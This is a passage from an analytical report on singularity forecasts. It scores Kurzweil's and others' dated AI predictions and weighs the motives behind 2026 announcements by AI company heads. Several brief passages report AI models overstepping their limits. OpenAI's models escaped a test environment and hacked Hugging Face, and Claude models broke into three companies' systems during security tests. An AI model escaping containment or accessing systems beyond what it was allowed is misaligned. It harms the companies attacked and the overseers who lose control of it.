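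Measuring the feedback loop would weaken the charge of prophecy, because advocates could replace a date with a condition that anyone can check. Suppose some agreed index of capability doubles in six months, and each later doubling takes a fraction q of the time the previous one took. If q is 0.9, the formula reaches infinity in five years. If q is 0.95, it takes ten years. If q is 1, growth is exponential and the formula never reaches infinity, and if q is more than 1, growth is slowing down. A change of about 5 percent in q can therefore move the date from five years to ten, or from ten years to never, and that is far smaller than the 30 percent change that Google DeepMind could not distinguish from chance.

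Advocates who named their index and published q in advance would be making a conditional prediction of the kind Popper accepted, which a year's figures could prove wrong. If the prediction held, it would be good evidence that AI was accelerating its own development, but not that the acceleration would last long, since every real process of this kind meets a limit. It would also add no support for Kurzweil's date of 2045, which he based on the falling price of computing.

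## How past predictions by advocates and sceptics turned out

Readers who cannot judge Kurzweil's curves can still check the predictions he based on them. He has published dated predictions since the 1980s, and many of the dates have passed. Sceptics have made fewer checkable predictions, but events in 2026 have proved some of them wrong.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted what life would be like in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded his own 147 predictions for 2009, rating 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. By "essentially correct" he meant that he expected them to come true within a couple of years. Together, the correct and "essentially correct" predictions made up 127 of the total, or 86 percent.

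Journalists scored Kurzweil much lower. The New Atlantis reported that Alex Knapp, who checked the same list for Forbes, found most of the predictions wrong. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), a critic recalled Kurzweil telling a 2005 conference that computers would "disappear" into clothing and surroundings by 2010, and complained that Kurzweil defended such claims on technicalities.

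Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers grade the book's predictions for 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) describes how he split them into 172 statements and recruited judges on the forums LessWrong and Reddit. Nine people made 531 assessments, rating statements as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Each judge worked through the statements in a random order, so nobody could choose only the easy ones. Armstrong gave Kurzweil until 2011, two extra years, but told the judges to read ambiguous wording as a reader in 1999 would have understood it, without giving him the benefit of the doubt. He also told them not to mark down trivial predictions, so "Computers will get faster" would count as true.

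A second group of volunteers, on a site called Youtopia, judged the same statements but could choose which ones to work on. *Assessing Kurzweil* gives both groups' results. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements from Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the percentages.

| Predictions for | Judges | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
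|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% (correct or essentially correct) | 12% (partly correct) | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil and the volunteers disagreed mostly about what his predictions meant, but some of the gap between their scores comes from how they counted. If an idea fails along with three claims that depend on it, a judge who scores each claim separately records four failures, while a judge who scores them together records one. Lateness explains little of the gap, since the volunteers allowed two extra years and Kurzweil would still have scored 78 percent without the predictions he rated "essentially correct".

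Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that most portable computers would not have keyboards by 2009, and later graded this correct by counting MP3 players, cameras and game players. A reader in 1999 would probably have thought of laptops, which still had keyboards in 2009. Kurzweil replied that he had meant devices that "make phone calls, access the Web, monitor body functions, provide directions". That description excludes cameras and most MP3 players, but it fits mobile phones, many of which had only a number pad. A fair judge could therefore call the prediction either true or false.

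He also predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. His evidence included iPods worn on blouses, a running shoe with a microprocessor in its sole, and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. If "embedded" means "built in", the shoe would count but the jacket would not, and the prediction's accuracy would still depend on how many people owned such shoes.

Whether Kurzweil was right that people would commonly use translating telephones in 2009 depends on what "commonly" means. He granted that no such product was on sale in June 2009, but translation apps appeared later that year, and one became the most popular iPhone app in Japan within days of launching there. He was right by a few weeks if "commonly used" means that anyone can buy one, but wrong if it means that ordinary people regularly talk through one. In all three cases Kurzweil chose the reading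 that favoured him, though none of these gradings is dishonest.

Predictions that combine several claims are also hard to score. Knapp's list includes Kurzweil's prediction that the economy would keep expanding and that cheaper computing would lower prices outside the computer industry. The United States spent the first half of 2009 in a deep recession. Consumer prices did fall slightly that year, but mainly because of the recession and cheaper oil. Kurzweil might get some credit if each claim is scored separately, but he would get none if the whole prediction has to be right.

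Even if assessors agreed on the percentage of predictions that came true, it would not measure skill, because safe predictions raise the score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half the marks for predicting that most local roads would not change. Sceptics can also score well with safe predictions. Dan Luu, who compared the records of several futurists, credited Bryan Caplan with 100 percent accuracy, which Caplan achieved by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's bad ones.

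A better test would compare Kurzweil with other people who had made predictions on the same questions in 1999, but nobody collected their answers. Armstrong thought most people would have done a lot worse on the predictions for 2019. He called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". That seems fair for 2009 and rather generous for 2019, when the judges found more than half the statements plainly false. The poor self-assessment is also a reason to discount the 86 percent that Kurzweil's admirers often repeat.

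### Is AI always twenty years away?

Other forecasters have tended to predict dates a similar number of years ahead. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

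The predicted dates varied widely, and forecasters often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years after the forecaster was writing. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 (34 percent) fell in that range, as did 13 of the other 33 (39 percent). Fifteen older predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at this task.

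Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 comparison of expert and non-expert forecasts rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column as identifying experts. It recorded how each forecaster reached a date, and "expert authority" was one of the possible entries. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the data by profession.

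| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People who had chosen to work on AGI were the most optimistic, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose that work. The table does not show which group was right. Every group except the last favoured dates 10 to 25 years away, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. Such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, and far enough away that few people will remember the forecast when the date comes. If each generation keeps predicting AI in twenty years, one will eventually be right, so a correct prediction by the latest generation would be weak evidence that its members knew how to forecast.

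Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion that forecasters place the event just before their own deaths, in time to be saved by it, a pattern Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine had named the Maes-Garreau law. They could estimate a life expectancy for the people behind 55 predictions, and only 12 of those (22 percent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The strict version of the law therefore does not hold for these data. The looser complaint that forecasters place the event within their own lifetimes needs a different test, because a thirty-year-old who says "twenty years" will fit that pattern whether or not he fears death.

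### Dates that fall before 2030

Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. By December 2026, with four years left, AI had outdone the best mathematicians on famous problems but had not surpassed people in every field. He also predicted that the means to create such intelligence would exist within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. Whether he was right depends on whether the technology of that year proves to have been enough.

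Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test has much clearer terms. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor put up $20,000 for charity through the Long Now Foundation, with Kapor betting that no computer would pass by 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each spend two hours exchanging text messages with each of four candidates, one computer and three people. They also rank the candidates from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

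The test is hard enough that even a machine that imitated people perfectly could fail a trial, because the judges would sometimes rank two of the people above it by chance. The rules also let anyone invent a life story, so lying gives the computer no special advantage. A committee of three, including one member for each side, sets the detailed procedures.

Kurzweil has been strict about what counts as passing the Turing test. When supporters of the chatbot Eugene Goostman announced in 2014 that it had passed, he judged it inadequate and posted a transcript. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the bet to forecasters on Metaculus, and by October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning. On a separate Metaculus question,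 about a long test with well-informed judges, the median forecast was May 2029, which would leave little time before the bet's deadline.

In a film Kurzweil made, his computer character fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He argued that his vision would still be "essentially correct" in that case, because his critics expected it to take centuries. A four-year delay would still prove those critics wrong. But Kapor's bet was only about 2029, and naming a date loses much of its value if the forecaster excuses missing it.

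The AI Futures Project, a group founded by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, a fictional company automates its own programming and then builds superintelligence during 2027. In one ending, the machines kill everyone by mid-2030. Kokotajlo had some standing as a forecaster because of his 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like". *Introducing AI 2027*, a post announcing the scenario on the friendly blog Astral Codex Ten, judged that the essay could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years.

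The AI Futures Project objected when people read *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that 2027 was roughly the most likely single year, which need not be the median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 percent to 2027, 10 percent to each of the next four years and the remaining 40 percent to later dates. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is 2030. When *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was 2031.

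Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts have moved a long way. Kokotajlo's was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. By January 2026 it had moved back to the end of 2030, and Lifland's to 2035. Newspapers reported a retreat, and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* was typical. The AI Futures Project complained that such reports compared its old most likely year with its new median. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

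Readers can reasonably conclude that nobody knows the date of AGI to within several years. But Kokotajlo has revised his forecasts as the evidence changed, rather than following the old habit of always saying twenty years. In 2018 he expected AGI in 52 years, and in January 2026 he expected it in about five.

The AI Futures Project has also graded its own predictions more harshly than Kurzweil graded his. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress during 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI solved 85 percent of a standard set of software repairs by mid-2025, but the best real model solved 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. A later grading put the overall pace at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's.

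Some of these scores, like Kurzweil's, depend on what they are measured against. The length of programming task that AI could complete grew at 66 percent of the rate on a graph the group had published, but that graph contained an error, and the figure was 104 percent against a corrected curve. Lifland also warned in an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that each of the scenario's details was unlikely. He put the chance that AI would develop the particular goals it describes at perhaps 10 or 20 percent. Doubts about such details therefore don't rule out taking the scenario's dates seriously.

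Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027 will be the first to be tested. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that it will have clearly proved wrong by the middle of that year, although it also predicts that AI will by then be doing tasks that take a research engineer a full day. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested models that fell far short of people at inventing a training method, which suggests that the doubt is justified.

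### Scoring the sceptics

Sceptics are harder to score because most of them give no date when they predict that something will not happen. Rodney Brooks is an exception. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, running to 2050. Brooks (2019), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*, began reviewing them every year. His 2017 estimate that human-level machines were well over a century away could be proved wrong at any time, but probably nobody alive today will see it confirmed.

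Some sceptical arguments do not rule out any observable outcome. A machine that behaved exactly like a person would not refute Searle, because his argument is about minds, not behaviour. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, nevertheless examined his argument and Dreyfus's criticism alongside Kurzweil's forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala had earlier suggested a testable claim that follows from Searle's argument: an AI based on a modified human brain should seem conscious sooner than one based on clever algorithms. Today's chatbots are based on algorithms, and no one has built an AI from a modified human brain to compare them with.

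Several sceptics made claims that have since proved wrong. The Bringsjords' remark about toddlers is one example, and Aaronson's guess of centuries or millennia looks likely to be another. In 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, offered Elon Musk a bet against AGI by 2029 and listed tasks that AI would still be unable to do. Other experts raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk did not respond (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). One of the tasks was to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can verify. AI has now done this for proofs much longer than those in most journals. Marcus could still point out that "arbitrary" means any proof at all, and the bet has three years left, but he would probably lose on that item.

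Professional forecasters have also been too cautious at times. Lifland wrote in July 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress" on two standard tests, one of competition mathematics and one of general academic knowledge. In a survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse, respondents overestimated how many of the software repairs AI would solve by the end of 2025, expecting 88 percent when the result was 81 percent, but they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

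Sceptics did best on older predictions. Turing expected in 1950 that by 2000 a computer would fool judges about 30 percent of the time, and Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by the same year. People who doubted those dates were right, as were those who in 1999 doubted that virtual reality would soon replace ordinary conversation. The judges of the 2019 predictions were unanimous on only five statements, all about lifelike projected images or artificial touch, and they marked all five false.

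### The mathematics of 2026

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala argued that people can schedule fairly well the solving of problems that need only steady work, but not of those that need a new idea. Their example of the latter was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians rarely tried to guess when anyone would prove it.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026). OpenAI had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in October. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had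 never expected to see that result proved in his lifetime, and he called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger Zvi, reprints Yudkowsky's reaction. Yudkowsky wrote that a week earlier, forecasters had still expected the proof in 2035, and that this was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. He argued that the methods should work on anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI.

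The proof shows that AI can solve a problem years earlier than the consensus expected, even when the problem needs new ideas. Anyone who expects human-level AI to be far off because it needs new ideas now has to explain why AI will not help to find those ideas. The proof does not improve anyone's record of predicting dates, because a warning sign is not a dated forecast.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) cautions that the ability to prove theorems may not carry over far beyond mathematics and programming, where a machine can check its own work. A model that solves the hardest problems might still struggle to plan a wedding. The article also notes that the proof resembles the mathematical work of improving AI models, so the proof could be an early sign of faster progress.

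A week before the proof, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had changed his mind about how soon superintelligence would arrive. Earlier in 2026 he would have put it at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. His new forecast deserves some weight because he moved against his own stated position, but he was extrapolating from mathematics to fields where nobody can check an answer so quickly.

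Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, was less impressed. In a debate Patel published on 27 November, after the Riemann proof, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. That makes him a sceptic by the standards of late 2026, but in 2012 the same date would have been just beyond the popular range of 16 to 25 years ahead. His date differs from Patel's by about a decade, while many earlier sceptics placed the event centuries away.

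### Capability, long life, abundance and 2045

Kurzweil was right about a good deal. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. His date of 2029 for human-level AI, which seemed extravagant in 1999, is now earlier than Erdil's estimate and close to Patel's. A commenter on Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil's predictions about software had done much better than those about hardware and biology, where he had expected too much change. For example, he expected computer chips to be made of carbon nanotubes by 2019, but manufacturers were still using silicon.

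Kurzweil's record gives readers more reason to trust his predictions about computers than those about how long people will live. His promise of a much longer life depends on biology. A proof about prime numbers does not show that doctors can stop people ageing, or that a copy of someone's brain would be the same person. AI could speed up medical research, but treatments still have to work in human bodies, and trials take time.

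Kurzweil's record on abundance is also poor. He predicted that cheap computing would bring economic expansion and falling prices in 2009, but neither happened. Of his predictions for 2019, Armstrong's judges rated "the human underclass continues as an issue" the most accurate. Kurzweil deserves credit for that prediction, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that better machines will make everybody rich.

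Nothing that happened in 2026 directly tests Kurzweil's forecast for 2045. Machines could take over human work by 2040, Erdil's date, without the billionfold increase in intelligence that Kurzweil expects. His longevity forecast is for 2029, the same year as his bet with Kapor. Official life tables can't test that forecast because he limited it to "diligent" people.

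## What advocates stand to gain, and whether that discredits them

Kurzweil sold products to the "diligent" people he expected to escape ageing. He and the physician Terry Grossman wrote books about staying alive until medicine can extend life indefinitely, and their company, Ray & Terry's Longevity Products, sold supplements to readers who wanted to try. In 2008 he and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in California, which is not an accredited university and earns money by teaching executives about fast-moving technologies. People who believed his forecasts were more likely to become customers of both businesses.

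Kurzweil's two businesses do not explain why he first made his forecasts. He published his 2029 date in 1999, when he was already a successful inventor and had neither business. At most, they gave him a reason not to change his mind later.

By 2026 the best-known people announcing the singularity ran companies that needed billions of dollars to develop AI. Exaggeration that might help an author sell more books may help a company head sway investors, customers, job applicants and legislators, so listeners have more reason to question the company head's motives.

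### The announcements of 2026

Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, spoke first. On 7 January, as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round, LaPresse (2026) reported that he had said on a podcast with Diamandis that "we have entered the technological singularity". He compared it to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole, and looked forward to an era of extraordinary abundance. At the end of the month, when AI agents were posting messages to one another on Moltbook, a new social network, Musk called this "just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). In late July he wrote, "We are in the Singularity" (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, 2026).

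Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more careful. In May he closed more than two hours of product announcements at Google's annual conference by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Hassabis and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand, and that he wanted to say what he was really thinking. In June he told a Stanford audience that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in the foothills (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

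Sam Altman of OpenAI went further on a podcast released on 25 July. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said, adding that he had waited for it his whole life and expected it to be "hugely positive". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI had revealed days earlier that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Altman uses the word differently from Kurzweil, whose predicted date is still nineteen years away. Kurzweil expects an unmistakable break, while Altman thinks the change can begin when people are still in control and daily life seems normal, as Fortune (2026) explains.

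Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had already rejected the idea in an interview published two days before Altman's podcast. "It is made up that there's going to be a singularity," he said, as quoted in Entrepreneur's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Hype Is Fueling Fear*. He suggested that people who speculate about it often want to seem intellectually superior, according to TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls fear of mass job losses* (2026). Yet he also thinks machines have reached human level, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. The two opinions are compatible, because a machine about as good as a person need not set off an intelligence explosion.

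Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had offered Musk a bet against AGI, objected that none of these company heads had defined the singularity. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tried several definitions himself. If the singularity means that technology has escaped human control, it has not happened, because people can still switch the machines off. If it means abundance, that has not arrived, and neither has Kurzweil's merger of brains with computers. Good's definition requires a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at everything. Marcus listed ten things that even a machine merely as good as the best people should be able to do, and he thought current AI could do two at most. He made that count before AI's mathematical breakthroughs of the autumn, but success in one field cannot settle a test that covers many abilities.

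Marcus's complaint about definitions is fair to Musk and Altman but slightly unfair to Hassabis, who told his interviewer that he took the singularity to mean "the era that we're in". That definition doesn't help much, because it makes the claim true whatever machines can do and fits poorly with the word "foothills", which suggests the singularity is still ahead. Marcus thought "foothills" the safer statement.

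An article from the University of Sydney claims that "singularity" has a precise meaning, taken from Vinge, in which machines exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves. It argues that OpenAI's systems do neither, since a language model's network is frozen by the time anyone uses it. But engineers already use frozen models to help build new ones, so improvement could still compound from one generation to the next. Nick Bostrom offered a better reason for caution. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes his comparison with falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the point of no return without noticing. If he is right, Altman could be correct without being able to know it, and his announcement would be only a guess.

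### Whether the talk raises money

Musk is the easiest advocate to accuse of using such announcements as sales talk. In 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, and when 2025 passed without it he moved the date to 2026 (Electrek, 2026). In March 2026, with Tesla's sales falling for a second year, he made a new claim about Tesla and AGI, which Electrek saw as another attempt to tie the company to enthusiasm for AI.

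Critics have made the same charge against Anthropic, the developer of Claude. On 4 June it said that AI might soon design its own successors and that the world should have the option of slowing down or pausing. Days earlier it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and a recent funding round had valued it at close to $1 trillion. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think the statement was "a genuine call to slow down", and notes that sceptics see such statements as business strategy.

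The timing of the warning is weaker evidence than it looks, because a financial event would have fallen within a few weeks of any month Anthropic's managers had chosen. The company raised money in May and filed in June. In August reporters learned its revenue and the size of the market it planned to describe to investors, and in October it published its filing. To show that money prompted the warning, critics would have to show that warnings cluster around fundraising more than they would by chance, and nobody has done so.

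It is also unclear whether investors reward such claims. Roytburg's article discusses why the stock market did not react when Huang declared that AGI had arrived. Anthropic could show investors its revenue, which reached an annual rate of $65 billion in August, more than seven times the figure at the end of 2025, as Kahn (2026) reports from Bloomberg in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Exaggeration is more useful to a company that has little else to offer, so the charge is more plausible against Musk's claims for Tesla than against a company whose customers already pay.

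### Whether warnings are advertisements

A company's reasons for warning that its product may kill people are much less obvious than its reasons for promising abundance. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat enthusiasm and alarm as two forms of the same hype. An October 2026 essay in Prospect similarly argues that boosters and doomers "both ultimately proclaim the technology's awesome power". Critics of Anthropic call the tactic "doom marketing", which Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) explains as presenting products as so good that they're bad.

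Huang made the accusation more specific in September, when he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model fits his description rather well. In April the company declined to release Mythos, warning that the model could break through security across the internet, and by June it had made an equally powerful model available to some customers.

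Warnings that serve as advertising can still be accurate. OpenAI's models did break into Hugging Face, and Claude models broke into the systems of three companies during security tests in July. The marketing argument is a reason to check such warnings, and in this case both developers were right about what their models could do but failed to control them.

Warnings also put people off. The investor Gavin Baker complained that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had helped turn the public against AI and stir up opposition to data centres. Amodei answered that people distrusted AI for other reasons, chiefly that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. Baker and the marketing critics can both be right, because the effect of a warning on business depends on who hears it. One that frightens a voter may impress a bank looking for the most capable security software.

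Warnings that AI could cause extinction are older than the companies that now repeat them, which also counts against the marketing argument as a general explanation. Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky all wrote about extinction when they had no AI product to sell. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title warns against building what AI companies are trying to build. Salesmanship may still explain why a company repeats the warning and how it words it.

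### Whether warnings are lobbying

Some critics think the warnings are aimed at the government. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", which means using rules to protect a company from competition. He thinks Anthropic spreads fear so that legislators will impose requirements only Anthropic can easily meet. Huang hinted at the same thing in July, when he told Axios (2026) that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage".

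A large company can gain from a rule that it also has to obey, because a fixed cost always takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If complying with a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year, that is 0.03 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion and 4 percent for one that takes in $500 million.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, and that many of the laws it has supported exempt companies below some level of revenue or training spending. These exemptions address much of the concern about start-ups, but they do less for a mid-sized rival just above the threshold, which would pay the full $20 million. Kahn added that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though each has to follow food safety rules. That shows regulation can leave room for competition, but a restaurant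 costs much less to open than a laboratory that trains the largest models.

Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* answers with the economist George Stigler's theory that industries as a rule acquire regulation for their own benefit, which implies that the leaders do not expect the regulation to bankrupt them. Trump's question can also support the opposite conclusion, that people who ask for rules harmful to their business must be frightened. Which reading fits depends on the details of the rules, so general suspicion of business cannot settle the matter.

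By September Huang had changed his accusation. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that he advised people to "read between the lines" and said the companies were asking for relief from existing laws, not for more laws. That contradicts what he had said in July, though part of it is true. Amodei wants the government to waive antitrust law so that rival companies can agree on how fast to improve their products, which would be illegal in most industries. Huang also admitted that he didn't know anyone's motives.

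Huang has a motive too, since Nvidia sells more chips when the AI industry grows and governments restrict it less. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book", meaning promoting what he had already invested in, but that he also seemed a genuine optimist. If having an interest were enough to discredit a speaker, it would discredit Huang's dismissal of the singularity as well as Altman's announcement of it.

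### Present harms, eugenics and the rich

Some critics would object to talk of superintelligence even from people with nothing to sell, because it draws attention away from the harms AI already does. An essay in Prospect lists several, including the theft of intellectual property, job losses, the mistreatment of workers and the power that a few companies have gained. In the essay, Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns that governments will neglect existing technology if they build regulations around a "future fantasy".

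Legislators do have limited time, so the worry is reasonable. But some measures serve both purposes. An inspector inside an AI company could look for signs of a runaway machine and also find out why a model broke into another company's systems last month. Stilgoe's objection is strongest against proposals that would apply only to a machine nobody has built. Experiments can show whether warnings about extinction make ordinary readers care less about present harms, but a legislature's agenda also depends on lobbyists and party leaders.

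The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the movement's ideas descend from eugenics, the project of improving humanity by controlling who has children. The science writer Adam Becker argued in 2025 that the ideas serve the rich.

A forecast's origins, like its resemblance to religion, cannot make it false, but they matter if advocates have inherited a mistaken assumption. They may have inherited the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. Eugenicists ranked people on that basis, and Chalmers conceded that his argument for a singularity needs intelligence to be one measurable thing. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, two professors at the University of Sydney, reject that idea. In a passage that The Week quotes, they say there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at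 others that any child can do. Advocates can fall back on a narrower claim. An intelligence explosion needs machines that are better than people at designing machines, and engineers can measure that skill without measuring overall intelligence.

The advocates partly admit Becker's charge. Amodei has said that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power, because developing and running it takes so much computing. But there are rich people on the other side too. Huang, whose fortune Entrepreneur puts at $173 billion, calls the singularity made up, and Baker, an investor, wants the industry to sound more cheerful. A reader can therefore infer little about a person's view from their wealth.

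### When speaking or acting costs something

Whether an advocate gave something up to speak is a better test of sincerity than guesses about motive. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could talk more freely about its dangers. He no longer had an employer whose products his warnings might promote, though at 75 he could afford to leave. In September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that an estimate of more than 10 percent for human extinction through AI within a decade was "not unreasonable". His resignation is good evidence that he means it, but it does not make the estimate reliable, because building neural networks and estimating the odds of an unprecedented event are different skills. According to *Prospect*, very few cognitive scientists share his suspicion that today's AI is conscious.

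Jacob Coxon gave up more relative to what he had. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage of development that gives a model most of its knowledge. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because both companies were "gambling with our lives". He had worked there for four months and would have owned his shares after six. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him as saying that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's value. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

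Coxon answered the marketing charge by saying that executives and senior researchers choose sensible wording for the press and express more fear in private, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. If so, their public statements understate what they believe, whereas marketing would exaggerate it. Evan Hubinger, whose estimate Hinton defended, leads safety research at Anthropic and had not resigned. He supported Coxon, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

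However, Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety and was worried about what competition would make it do later. Axios called him a whistleblower, but he had exposed no hidden wrongdoing, and Gizmodo expressed astonishment that such old news had caused such a stir. He was reporting a belief, and his sacrifice is evidence that he holds it. Resignations are also a lopsided sample, because worried researchers who quit get more press than calm ones who stay. Readers cannot tell from a few departures how many insiders agree.

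Amodei has so far lost less by calling for a slowdown. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments then negotiate with authoritarian ones. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic promised to take only the first of these steps on its own, and that letting outside evaluators watch is not slowing down. Anderson Morris writes in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* that Amodei was not calling for a pause in training either.

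A critic can accept that an advocate is sincere and still object to his plan. Dave Karpf, who often analyses technology manifestos, does roughly this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and doubts that the industry should police itself.

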